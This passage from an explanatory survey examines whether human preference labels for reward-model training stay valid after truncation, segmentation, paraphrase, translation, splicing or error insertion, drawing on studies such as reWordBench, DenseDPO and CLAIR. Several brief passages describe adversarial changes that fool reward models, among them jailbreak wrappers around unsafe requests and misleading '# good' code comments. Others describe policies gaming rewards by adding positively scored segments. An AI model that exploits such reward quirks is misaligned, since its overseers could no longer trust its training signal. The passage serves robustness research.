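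| What PPO rewarded | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected win rate (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before PPO) | 18.89 | 25.1 | 7.33 |
| Whole responses | 27.05 | 31.3 | 7.46 |
| Sentences | 25.56 | 32.8 | 7.51 |
| Tokens | 27.82 | 27.2 | 7.58 |
| Segments | 31.05 | 34.0 | 7.65 |
| Segments, scored by a whole-response reward model | 14.39 | 11.1 | 6.61 |
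| Whole responses, scored by the segment reward model | 27.15 | 30.9 | 7.38 |

Segment rewards did best on all three tests. On Llama-3-8B, a larger model, they also beat whole-response rewards on AlpacaEval, 25.11 percent to 21.20 percent. Their lead over token rewards there was 1.3 points, which is within the sampling error.

When the segment reward model scored only whole responses, it did about as well as an ordinary one, so the benefit seems to come from attaching rewards to particular passages. Using an ordinary reward model to score the segments left Phi3-mini worse than before training. This fits the earlier finding that such models can give arbitrary scores to unfinished text.

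Adjusting for position mattered as much as using segments. Without the adjustment, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 19.64 percent and responses grew longer. The likely reason is that the reward model learns an average score but PPO maximizes a total, so the language model can increase its reward by adding segments with positive scores. Subtracting the typical score at each position removes much of that incentive.

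### Why the segment scores aren't unique

Training can give a good result even if some segments have the wrong scores. In the programming example, A's total lead of 1.5 could come from segment leads of +3, −1 and −0.5, of +0.5, +0.5 and +0.5, or of −2, +3 and +0.5. All three sets of scores give exactly the same loss, although the answer with the higher code score isn't the same in all of them. Averaging doesn't remove the ambiguity, because both answers have three parts and each total is just divided by three.

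More labels don't necessarily determine how a response's score is divided among its segments. The reward model's input includes everything before a segment, so it could put the entire score on the last one, like the token-level model in Rashid and colleagues' example. If a phrase had to receive the same score wherever it appeared, comparisons of many overlapping responses would narrow down the possible scores, much as simultaneous equations do. But then the model couldn't take context into account.

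*Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (Zhang, Hong and Yu, 2025) has the same ambiguity because it fits an average of scores given after each token to whole-response labels.

The PPO results suggest that Yin and colleagues' model learned useful segment scores, but the only direct evidence about individual scores is a handful of examples. In one, an answer about earthquakes repeats the same sentence. The segment model gave the repetitions low scores, while a token-level model still rewarded some of their words. These examples can't show how often the scores match human judgments, so researchers would have to ask people to compare the segments.

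### Judging video segments afresh

In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) asked people to do this with video. They were using DPO to improve a video generator and had noticed that annotators often preferred slow clips, which tend to have fewer visible flaws. Two independently generated videos also show different movements, so comparing them second by second makes little sense.

The team made comparable videos by partly covering a real video with random noise and having the generator remove the noise. Doing this twice with different noise gave two videos with nearly the same motion but different details. Annotators could then compare the same second in both.

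In more than 60 percent of the pairs, each video was better in at least one segment. Labeling every segment with the pair's overall winner would mislabel some segments in each of these pairs.

That figure isn't a flip rate. About two-thirds of the whole-video comparisons ended in ties, and a tie has no winner to pass on to the segments. Many of the mixed pairs may have been among those ties. Annotator error can also make a pair look mixed. If one video is better throughout and annotators misjudge each of its five one-second segments 15 percent of the time, independently, they would record wins for both videos in 56 percent of such pairs.

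The training results suggest that much of the disagreement was real. The DenseDPO loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{f=1}^{F}\ell_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

where $F$ is the number of segments, $\Delta_f$ is the first video's lead in DPO score on segment $f$, and $\ell_f$ is 1 if annotators preferred the first video there and −1 if they preferred the second. Tied segments contribute nothing. With correct labels, the leads in the programming example would add up to $3+1+0.5=4.5$ instead of 1.5. If every $\ell_f$ is the same, the formula becomes the ordinary DPO loss for the whole pair.

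Wu and colleagues could therefore test what happens when the segments share a label. They took a majority vote of the segment labels in each pair and used the result as the whole-video label for training. An automatic evaluator, VisionReward, scored the trained models' videos for 128 prompts.

| Labels used in training | Match with prompt | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Amount of motion |
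|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human label per video pair | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Majority vote of segment labels | 0.847 | 0.342 | 0.608 | 0.645 |
| Separate segment labels | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| Separate labels, 20% reversed | 0.846 | 0.368 | 0.602 | 0.678 |
| Separate labels, 40% reversed | 0.782 | 0.250 | 0.556 | 0.668 |

The majority labels did no better than labels on whole videos, and the separate labels beat both. This suggests that the mixed labels were not mostly mistakes, since voting would have removed many mistakes and should have helped. Some of the difference may have another cause, because voting also assigns a winner to tied segments and discards pairs with a tied vote. Visual quality stayed above the level reached with whole-video labels even when 20 percent of the separate labels were reversed at random, but fell well below it when 40 percent were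 reversed.

Shorter segments also helped an AI judge. OpenAI's o3 agreed with people on 53 percent of five-second videos, barely better than guessing, but on 70 percent of one-second segments. Taking a majority vote of its segment judgments raised its agreement on whole videos to 71 percent. Such a vote can fail, as in the programming example, where B wins two of the three parts but A is the better answer because its code works.

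### Intermediate stages of an image

*Diffusion* image generators start with random noise and remove it step by step. The usual way to train them with DPO applies the label on two finished images to every intermediate image that led to them. This assumes that the preference is the same at every step, which the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) calls a key limitation.

*Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two images of a cat jumping on a dog. People would prefer the image with the better layout, even though the cat's leg in that image merges into the dog's body. Copying the label to the steps that fill in detail would reward the worse details. Liang and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens, which they say is hard to measure because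 judging aesthetics separately would require new annotations.

Step-by-step preference optimization (SPO) makes a new comparison at each step. From one noisy image, the generator produces four slightly cleaner candidates. A preference model picks the best and worst for training, and a randomly chosen candidate becomes the starting point for the next step. All four come from the same image, so they differ mainly in small details.

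The preference model still depends on inherited labels. To train it, Liang and colleagues added the same amount of noise to both images in a labeled pair and assumed that people's preference would stay the same. They didn't trust this model on very noisy images, so they treated the noisiest quarter of the process as a tie. When they included that quarter, the automatic aesthetic score fell from 5.887 to 5.111, below the untrained generator's 5.365.

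Those early stages may still contain useful information. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes the preference model's inaccuracy to noisy images and reports that, with a better judge, comparisons at high noise levels are crucial.

One drawback of judging each step separately is that the images match their prompts less well than with ordinary DPO. On GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt asked for, SPO scored 55.2 percent and DPO 59.6, compared with 53.4 for the untrained generator. SPO did beat DPO on visual appeal, in 58 percent of comparisons in a study with ten participants. The label on the finished image reflects whether the right objects are in the right places, and comparisons between near-identical candidates miss much of that information.

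### New judgments for segments of text

Two written responses rarely line up as neatly as DenseDPO's videos. The second sentence of one may answer the question while the second sentence of the other is still introducing it. Researchers working on mathematical reasoning avoid this problem by comparing different continuations of the same text. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes an earlier method, Step-DPO, that keeps the correct steps at the start of a solution and compares a correct next step with an incorrect one. Full-Step-DPO extends the feedback to every step, using rewards from a model that scores the steps automatically. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also starts from identical earlier steps and trains on the best and worst candidates for the next one.

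The same approach could work for medical advice, but each comparison would need a new judgment. A judge could compare the warning about blood pressure with the remark about headaches, each read as the next sentence after the opening "I'm not sure there's a simple answer to that". Both sentences would have the same context, and the label would apply to the choice between them regardless of how either response ended.

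## Paraphrasing and translating both responses

Unlike truncation, a paraphrase is meant to keep all of a response's content, but it changes the writing. People judge both, so a preference that depends on the writing can disappear or reverse.

### How a rewrite can change the preference

The ibuprofen label would probably stay valid after a paraphrase, because it depends on a warning that only A contains. But suppose someone who has just failed a driving test asks what to do next. Two responses give the same advice about practicing and rebooking, one kindly and the other curtly, and people prefer the kind one. If a language model rewrites both in the same neutral style, it keeps the advice but removes the difference in tone that the label was based on.

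Length, confidence and layout can matter in the same way. In one reWordBench example, the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark." and the rejected one is a full sentence naming three animals. The paraphraser changed the chosen response to "Shark and dolphin." and made the rejected one slightly longer, so the label is still valid. The label would be less certain if the paraphraser had also expanded the short answer into a sentence.

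Let $C$ be the chosen response's lead in content and $S$ its lead in style, so that its total lead is $C+S$. If the paraphraser removes a fraction $\kappa$ of every style difference, the lead becomes $C+(1-\kappa)S$. A response that leads by 1 in style and trails by 0.4 in content wins by 0.6 before paraphrasing, but loses afterward if $\kappa$ exceeds 0.6.

With $\kappa=1$, only the lead in content remains. Suppose the leads in content and style are independent and normally distributed with mean zero across pairs, and style accounts for a share $v$ of the variance in the total lead. Then the correlation between the old and new leads is $\sqrt{1-v}$, and the flip rate is $\arccos(\sqrt{1-v})/\pi$, by the same geometry as for truncation. The flip rate is 10 percent if style accounts for a tenth of the variance, 17 percent for a quarter, and 25 percent for half.

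Some labels depend almost entirely on style. *RMGAP* (2026), a test for reward models, has four responses in different styles for each item, and a separate prompt asking for each style. To check whether reward models are consistent, *RMGAP* paraphrases the prompts and leaves the responses unchanged. Rewriting all four responses in one style would remove the differences that the labels depend on.

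The paired responses in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) have similar general quality but differ in whether they meet a particular user's needs. A language model given a list of those needs agreed with human ratings on 97.5 percent of 2,830 pairs. Labels that depend on specific content like this should stay valid after any paraphrase that keeps that content.

### Rewriting one response or both

If a rewrite makes both responses better or worse by the same amount, the change cancels out of the Bradley-Terry difference. Wu and colleagues rely on this in reWordBench. They concede that putting quotation marks around a response could justify a lower score, but the ranking shouldn't change if both responses get them.

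A paraphraser can affect the two responses differently even when it gets the same instruction for both. If it writes well, it will improve a clumsy response more than a polished one, which narrows the gap in writing quality between them.

If a developer rewrites only one response, no similar change to the other offsets the effects of the rewrite. A polished version of the rejected response may then be better than the chosen one. Even if every label stays correct, rewriting only the chosen responses would let a reward model identify them by the paraphraser's style, without learning anything about quality.

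A transformation can also change the two responses in opposite directions. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), one pair answers the question of when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The researchers added a warning to the chosen answer, August 2, that it might be harmful or misleading, and an assurance to the rejected answer, July 4, that it was helpful and safe. They class this change as preserving meaning, and a historian would still pick August 2. But a reader who doesn't know the date could reasonably trust July 4 more.

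### How reWordBench alters its test pairs

reWordBench applies 28 changes to pairs from RewardBench and keeps the original labels. Nine use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks, appending a random web address or encoding the prompt in a simple cipher. Ten imitate natural variation, including paraphrase, typing errors and a deleted word. The other nine target particular kinds of content. Four of these wrap unsafe requests in "jailbreak" prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, four alter Python code, and one swaps the answer formats in math problems.

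For the paraphrases, Wu and colleagues told Llama-3-70B-instruct to reword the prompt and both responses, maintain the style, and keep the meaning completely the same. If the model did maintain the style, less of the style lead disappeared than in the driving-test example. In a separate back-translation test, they translated the text into Spanish and back five times.

Texts altered by back-translation, word deletion, or conversion to speech and back also had to pass an automatic check. A program turned the original and altered texts into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and the team redid the alteration if the cosine similarity was below 0.7 (identical texts score 1). The check compares each text with its own earlier version, not with the rival response, and a medical warning might well pass even if its "not" had been deleted.

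The team tested ten of the highest-ranked reward models on RewardBench. Seven output a score for each response, and three are language models that compare both responses and select the better one. The models range from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The table shows three of them, with accuracy before and after each change.

| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
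| Paraphrase | 91 → 75% | 88 → 80% | 92 → 82% |
| Back-translation | 90 → 75% | 88 → 74% | 92 → 79% |
| One letter replaced in 30% of words | 91 → 85% | 88 → 78% | 92 → 89% |
| One word deleted | 91 → 89% | 88 → 86% | 92 → 90% |
| "# bad" added to the correct code and "# good" to the wrong code | 93 → 22% | 96 → 56% | 99 → 42% |
| Rival's code added after each answer | 93 → 15% | 96 → 39% | 99 → 49% |

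The last two changes are adversarial, meaning they are designed to mislead the model. They don't change what the code does. Python ignores comments, and the added code never runs because it comes after the function has returned its result. The labels on these pairs depend on whether the code works, so they should stay valid, and the collapse in accuracy is almost certainly due to the models.

The drops after paraphrase are smaller and harder to interpret. Skywork-Reward lost 6 points when nearly a third of the words had typing errors, but 16 after a clean paraphrase. Typing errors make a text unfamiliar but leave most of its wording, tone and layout in place. The larger drop after paraphrase suggests that the model relied on something in the original wording, which may or may not have been a good reason to prefer the response. InternLM2, however, lost slightly more from the typing errors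 than from the paraphrase.

### Training a reward model on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then tried to make a reward model less sensitive to wording. They used HelpSteer2, a set of conversations with numerical ratings for each response, and had the same Llama model paraphrase every response. Here the paraphrase inherits a score instead of a preference label. If $y$ is the original response, $\tilde y$ its paraphrase and $s$ its rating, the simpler method treats the paraphrase as extra labeled data and minimizes

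$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y)-s\big)^2+\big(r_\phi(x,\tilde y)-s\big)^2\Big]$$

The other method adds a penalty for scoring the two versions differently:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\Big]$$

They set $\alpha$ to 10, so a one-point difference between the versions costs ten times as much as a one-point error on the original.

Both formulas require the paraphrase to deserve the same score as the original, which is a stronger assumption than a preserved preference. Suppose the kind response about the driving test is rated 4 and the curt one 3, and paraphrasing turns both into text that the reward model can't distinguish from the curt response. With the first formula, the curt text appears once with a target of 4 and twice with a target of 3. Its score settles at 3.33, so the kind response's lead shrinks from 1 to 0.67.

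With the second formula, the model's scores $k$ for the kind text and $c$ for the curt text minimize $(k-4)^2+10(k-c)^2+(c-3)^2$. This gives $k-c=1/21$, so the kind text's lead almost vanishes. That is an improvement if tone shouldn't affect the score, but if users want kindness, the penalty has trained their preference away.

The table compares the two methods with standard training. The drops are in percentage points.

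| | Standard | Paraphrases as extra data | Penalty on score differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: original accuracy | 93.6% | 93.0% | 90.5% |
| Chat: drop after paraphrase | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Chat: drop after other changes | 15.9 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| Chat Hard: original accuracy | 70.6% | 67.5% | 66.4% |
| Chat Hard: drop after paraphrase | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Chat Hard: drop after other changes | 17.1 | 13.3 | 8.9 |
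| Safety: original accuracy | 84.6% | 79.8% | 78.9% |
| Safety: drop after paraphrase | 11.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Safety: drop after other changes | 9.1 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning: original accuracy | 86.6% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| Reasoning: drop after paraphrase | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Reasoning: drop after other changes | 21.9 | 19.3 | 16.6 |

Training on paraphrases helped with changes the model had never seen, such as misleading text in the prompt, and the penalty helped more than the extra data. On paraphrases themselves, drops shrank for Chat and Safety but barely changed for Chat Hard, where the two responses often differ subtly. If paraphrasing reversed some of those preferences, no training method could have removed the drop. The model may also have failed to learn what it needed from HelpSteer2. The Reasoning figures are hard to interpret because the category consists of math and code, which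 the team lists as content it didn't paraphrase.

A model whose accuracy drops less after paraphrasing can still rank fewer paraphrased pairs correctly. On Chat Hard, subtracting the paraphrase drop from the original accuracy gives 64 percent for the standard model and 60 percent for the one with the penalty, which has the smaller drop. On Safety, the same subtraction gives about 73 percent for the standard model, 75 for the penalized model, and 77 for the model with extra data.

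The penalty lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Wu and colleagues put less weight on this loss because a model can score well on the original RewardBench by memorizing its quirks. Averaged over all the changes, their penalized model was the most accurate of the three on Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning. It may have lost accuracy on the original pairs because it rightly stopped relying on quirks, or because it stopped following real preferences about style, and we can't tell which from the benchmark's labels.

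The penalized model also selected better responses. The team generated 64 responses to each prompt and had each reward model select one. An AI judge preferred the penalized model's selection to the standard model's in up to 59 percent of cases. The judge, Llama-3-70B-instruct, had also written the paraphrases, so a different judge would have provided stronger evidence.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

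DPO also produces a reward model, since the score $s_\theta$ in its loss can rank responses. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call this an *implicit* reward model. An *explicit* reward model adds the usual layer that turns the language model's internal representation of the response into a number. They argue that implicit reward models depend more on a response's exact words than explicit ones do.

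The proof covers a simplified case in which every response is a single token and the internal representations stay fixed. Training then changes only the output weights of tokens that appear in the training responses, because a language model has a separate set of output weights for each token. For two tokens that never appear there, the difference in DPO scores stays at zero, so the implicit model ranks them no better than chance. An explicit model can do better, because if its representation of "certainly" resembles that of "yes", training on "yes" raises both scores.

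With longer responses, an implicit model can be less accurate than random guessing. Two words with similar meanings can often fill the same place in a sentence, so raising the probability of one can lower the probability of the other.

Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with prompts that ask whether a language model agrees with a statement. The chosen responses agreed, as in "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed. After training, the explicit and implicit models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models were right every time, and the implicit models were right about 2 percent of the time. The paraphrases still agreed or disagreed as the originals had, so the labels remained valid and don't explain the reversals.

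Preference labels are less certain to stay valid when the transformed responses are ordinary chat responses. The team trained both kinds of model on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on 200 other pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses in English, reusing as little of their wording as possible, and separately translated them into French and Spanish. The prompts stayed in English.

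| Average accuracy (%) | Original | Paraphrased | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward models | 75.2 | 68.7 | 64.5 | 66.2 |
| Implicit reward models | 64.6 | 57.9 | 61.6 | 61.2 |

The explicit model was more accurate in all 18 comparisons on the paraphrases (six language models, each trained three times) and in most of the comparisons on the translations. Razin and colleagues conclude that explicit models are more robust to changes in wording.

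The drops support this less clearly. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points for both kinds of model. Translation changes almost every word, so under the theory it should hurt implicit models most, but they lost only about 3 points while explicit models lost 9 to 11. Implicit models had less accuracy to lose, though. With 200 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of around 3 points from the choice of pairs alone, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

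The team read 40 of the paraphrases and judged 39 valid. The exception was a response to a prompt with only one correct answer, such as the name of a country. GPT-5 mini, another OpenAI model, then compared all 400 paraphrases with their originals and flagged nine as potentially invalid.

GPT-5 mini checked whether each rewrite kept the original meaning, but it never saw the two responses together, so it couldn't judge whether the preference still held. The kind and curt answers about the driving test would both pass after rewriting, even if nobody could still choose between them. A paraphraser that avoids the original wording may also make a crisp answer clumsy without changing its meaning.

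### Model errors and changed preferences

When a reward model reverses its ranking after a paraphrase, either the model is wrong about the new texts or the other response has become better. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* builds this distinction into its definition of an error. If $h$ is the score that people would give, a reversal counts against the model only if

$$h(x,y_w)>h(x,y_l)\quad\text{and}\quad h(\tilde x,\tilde y_w)>h(\tilde x,\tilde y_l)$$

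where the tilde marks the altered texts. The first condition comes from the original label. The second needs a new judgment, or an assumption.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also shows how easily a paraphrase can affect tone. Its search finds the words that most influence a reward model's score, has GPT-4o replace them with synonyms or similar phrases, and repeats this until the model reverses its ranking. One conversation begins with a user who feels much better after drinking a lot of alcohol. The chosen response starts "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down". The paraphrase starts "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", which is flippant for such a delicate subject. People might still prefer it to the alternative, which congratulates the user on enjoying alcohol, but probably by a smaller margin. Because the search stops only when the ranking reverses, it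 may favor paraphrases that actually make the chosen response worse.

Rewording only the instructions avoids much of this ambiguity. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) does this with models that score robot behavior. The recorded behavior stays the same, so if two instructions mean the same thing, a changed verdict must be the model's error. Some models that were accurate on average still gave different verdicts for equivalent instructions.

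When both responses change, comparing several reward models on the same paraphrases gives a rough upper limit on the flip rate, the share of pairs for which people's preference reverses. Suppose a model agrees with people's current preference with probability $a$, both before and after the rewrite. On a flipped pair, it agrees with the old label with probability $1-a$, so a flip rate of $f$ lowers its measured accuracy by $f(2a-1)$. About 20 percent of the labels would have to flip to explain Skywork-Reward's fall from 91 to 75 percent, compared with about 11 percent for InternLM2's fall from 88 to 80 percent.

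Both models judged the same texts, so the two figures can't both be the flip rate. If 11 percent of labels flipped, that would account for about 9 of the 16 points that Skywork-Reward lost, and the rest would be its own errors. The limit is only approximate, because flips are probably most common on close pairs, where reward models are often little better than guessing. A flip on such a pair lowers accuracy by less, so the true flip rate could be higher.

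New human labels for the paraphrased or translated pairs would show whether each change in the reward model's ranking was an error. If people still prefer the original winner, it was. If they now prefer the other response, the label flipped and the new ranking is correct. If they see no difference, neither ranking is wrong.

Relabeling pairs on which the reward model kept its ranking would also be important. If people's preference reversed and the model's didn't, the model is now wrong, but a test that keeps the original labels counts this as robustness.

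Reward models will mostly change their rankings on close pairs, so other annotators should judge untouched versions of the same selected pairs to measure baseline disagreement.

Neither of the two main paraphrase studies did this. Wu and colleagues call their altered texts reasonable after "some small-scale manual checks", and Razin and colleagues checked only whether the meaning stayed the same.

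### What native speakers prefer in translated pairs

The most direct evidence on translated pairs is the relabeling by native speakers in *M-RewardBench*, described earlier. The team translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate, then removed items that were badly translated or depended on English. One removed prompt asks for two rhymes for "moon". The chosen answer, "Soon, Loon", would no longer rhyme if translated literally, so keeping its label would have been meaningless.

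Before the team refined the dataset, the native speakers agreed with the English labels on 84.1 percent of pairs in Hindi, 86.7 percent in Indonesian and 80.0 percent in Spanish. Afterward, they agreed on 94.2, 95.3 and 98.0 percent. The later figures overstate how often the original labels stayed valid, because the team had changed some of those labels by then.

Even the earlier figures don't give a flip rate, because they lack an English control arm. If people disagree with 10 percent of the labels on the English text, the usual formula gives flip rates of about 7 percent for Hindi, 4 percent for Indonesian and 12 percent for Spanish. If they disagree with 20 percent, there is no sign of flips.

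One Indonesian example shows why the baseline matters. The prompt asks what happens if someone deliberately takes a large number of sleeping pills. The chosen response is a refusal, and the rejected one warns of serious complications and even death. A native speaker could easily prefer the warning, but so could an English speaker reading the original.

Reward models also did worse on the translations. Among the ten best, accuracy fell by an average of 6.2 points on Chat and 2.3 points on Reasoning. The smaller drop on Reasoning fits the idea that labels are most likely to stay valid when they depend on a correct answer, although mathematics and code may simply be easier for the models to process in another language. Translation quality explains some of the loss, since using Google Translate instead of a weaker system raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

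Translation can also alter tone, which is a common basis for preferences in chat. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a lead annotator worked from English translations to label phrases in AI responses as praise, disagreement and so on. Two native speakers per language then reviewed the labels on the original text and sometimes changed them. For example, both German speakers rejected "praise" as a label for some adjectives. "Praxisnah" is a plain description in German, but its translation, "practical", had looked like a compliment. The native speakers could see the lead annotator's labels, so they probably changed fewer than they would have otherwise.

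Some training data depends on the same shortcut. According to *M-RewardBench*, an earlier project generated responses in other languages, translated them back, had ChatGPT rank the translations and used the rankings to train a reward model. If translation makes a response sound warmer than the original, that response may be preferred for warmth that readers of the original don't see.

*PolyGuard* (2025), a project on detecting unsafe text, comes closer to a proper test. It collected safety labels for both source texts and their translations from people fluent in English and one of 16 other languages. Three people judged each of 50 items per language. For Arabic, the majority labels on the two versions had an agreement score of 0.96. The individual annotators agreed much less with one another (about 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so the high figure may partly reflect people repeating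 their answers when they judged the second version. Safety labels also apply to one text at a time, and a translation can keep both responses safe while changing which one reads better.

Later users of a translated dataset may not know how it was made. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) uses *M-RewardBench* to study whether AI judges score some languages more generously, and describes the dataset as professionally translated by people. *mR3* (2025) correctly describes it as machine-translated and then filtered by people. The difference matters when a judge's scores change between languages, because poor translation could be the cause.

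Developers can avoid inherited labels by collecting preferences in the target language. *mR3* lists one such dataset, IndoPref, which has 522 prompts written for Indonesian and responses from five language models. Human annotators labeled the Indonesian text itself, so a preference for a warmer tone or a more natural phrase applies to the wording that Indonesian readers will see.

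## Splicing and editing responses

Developers also make new preference pairs by joining parts of different responses, inserting an error into a good answer, improving a weak one, or pairing a prompt with an answer to a different prompt. Some of these pairs keep an inherited label, while others get an *assigned label*, which follows from how the developer built the pair. For example, a developer who adds a false date to a correct answer can mark the original as chosen without asking anyone to compare the two.

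An assigned label can still be wrong because the construction didn't work, for instance if the inserted "error" happens to be true.

### What an old label implies about a splice

Suppose response A has an opening worth 1 and an ending worth 5, while B has an opening worth 3 and an ending worth 1. If a response's value is the sum of these two parts, A wins by 6 to 4. Replacing A's opening with B's makes a response worth 8, better than either original, but replacing A's ending with B's makes one worth 2, worse than either.

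Now compare each spliced version of A with the untouched B. The part they share cancels, so only the other part matters. Writing $a_1, a_2$ for the values of A's opening and ending, and $b_1, b_2$ for B's, the two leads are

$$(b_1+a_2)-(b_1+b_2)=a_2-b_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (a_1+b_2)-(b_1+b_2)=a_1-b_1$$

A's leads over B after the two swaps add up to its original lead, which is positive because A won. At least one swap must therefore leave A ahead, but the label doesn't show which. Here A stays ahead with B's opening (8 to 4) and falls behind with B's ending (2 to 4). If A's opening and ending were worth 5 and 1 and B's were worth 1 and 3, the label would be the same but the results of the swaps would be reversed.

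| New pair | Values | Does A's old win carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| A with B's opening, against B | 8 to 4 | Yes |
| A with B's ending, against B | 2 to 4 | No |
| A, against A with B's opening | 6 to 8 | No |
| A, against A with B's ending | 6 to 2 | Yes |
| A's opening with B's ending, against B's opening with A's ending | 2 to 8 | No, if the label follows the openings |
| The same closing advice, worth 2, added to both | 8 to 6 | Yes |

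Under the simple model used for truncation, which assumes that the parts of a response are unrelated in quality, a splice that replaces a tenth of the preferred response A with text from B should still beat B about 90 percent of the time. But the original A should beat the splice only 60 percent of the time, because that comparison depends entirely on the replaced tenth. If the two responses exchange their second halves, choosing the one with A's opening is right half the time, because the new comparison depends on the difference between A's leads in the two halves. The old label reflects the sum of those leads, which in this model doesn't help predict the sign of the difference.

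Incoherent joins can break even the guarantee that one swap leaves A ahead. If a bad join lowers a response's score by 5 points, the two splices score 3 and −3, and both lose to B. In the ibuprofen example, joining B's "Yes, you can take them together" to A's warning about blood pressure would produce an answer that contradicts itself.

A bad join makes it safer to label the intact A as better than either splice, since A scores 6 and the splices now score 3 and −3. But a reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to detect bad joins without learning anything about medicine.

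### Inserting errors

In POVID, a set of preference pairs about images, each rejected response is a standard answer with hallucinations inserted, such as objects that aren't in the picture. The assigned labels should usually be right, since an invented object makes an answer worse.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on POVID with and without the images. The model trained without images couldn't check responses against the pictures, yet it identified the chosen response in 99.5 percent of held-out pairs. They traced this partly to descriptions unrelated to the question, which were a sign of an inserted hallucination.

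| Dataset | How the pairs were made | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Chosen response is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | Errors inserted into good answers | 100.0% | 99.5% | 31.5% |
| RLHF-V | People corrected flawed answers | 87.0% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| VLFeedback | AI judges compared separate answers | 87.1% | 85.4% | 59.8% |

Length explains little of the text-only models' accuracy, because they stayed accurate when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses. The text-only model also did almost as well on VLFeedback, whose responses were written separately, so editing isn't the only source of such clues. But training on POVID transferred worst to other datasets. A model trained on it with images scored 47.8 percent on one of them, slightly worse than guessing.

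POVID's labels can therefore have high judgment validity and poor training validity. Using the POVID model to select the best of 64 answers lowered the score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended questions about images, from 73.3 to 69.6. The same selection method improved results on two other benchmarks.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to train a text-only model alongside the main one and give each pair the weight

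$$w=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}$$

where the two losses come from the text-only model and the model with images. A pair that the wording gives away has a small text-only loss, so it gets little weight. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1 to 78.5 percent, while accuracy on held-out pairs from the training datasets fell from 91.4 to 90.2.

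If a question has a known answer, developers can also avoid editing by sampling several responses from one model and preferring the correct ones. Wrong responses may still have a recognizable style, but it won't come from editing only one response in the pair.

### Corrections and minimal revisions

Correcting a flawed response gives a better basis for a label than damaging a good one, because the editor has to identify what is wrong with the flawed response. For RLHF-V, people corrected the hallucinated passages in a model's answers, and the corrected version became the chosen response. Each label therefore reflects a human judgment about the changed passage, although a second person comparing the complete responses might disagree. Human editing doesn't remove the clues in the wording, as the 85.5 percent accuracy without images shows.

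D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) used an AI model to edit responses in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. In their method, CLAIR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers a prompt, and the stronger GPT-4-turbo makes the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging with as few changes as possible. The revision becomes the chosen response.

In one prompt, a user asks how relevant the example of a restaurant in Paris is to a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. The original answer gives the number of Paris restaurants as two in one line and three in the next. The revision corrects the first number, which is a good reason to prefer it. But it also removes a closing question to the user and adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. A reader who wanted a short answer might like the correction and dislike the addition.

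The revisions are less minimal than the name suggests. On average, the two responses in a CLAIR pair shared 43 percent of their distinct tokens, compared with 39 percent for two separate answers from the same Llama model.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested whether revision itself helps by making a control dataset in which GPT-4-turbo answered the same prompts from scratch and they always labeled its answers as chosen. They also had GPT-4-turbo judge pairs of Llama answers. The table shows how much training on each dataset changed Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. APO-zero, their alternative to DPO, explicitly raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's.

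| Training pairs | Change with DPO (points) | Change with APO-zero (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and its revision (CLAIR) | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Two Llama answers, compared by an AI judge | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Llama's answer and a separate GPT-4-turbo answer | −5.00 | −1.70 |

The chosen responses in the first and last rows come from the same strong model, so the large gap between those rows suggests that keeping the two responses similar matters. CLAIR beat ordinary AI judgments when training used APO-zero but did much worse than them with DPO. On a later version of the benchmark, its lead with APO-zero shrank from 3 points to 0.6. Each figure is the best of 18 checkpoints, which favors runs whose scores vary a lot.

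None of these scores shows how often a reader would prefer the revision.

### Answers to other prompts

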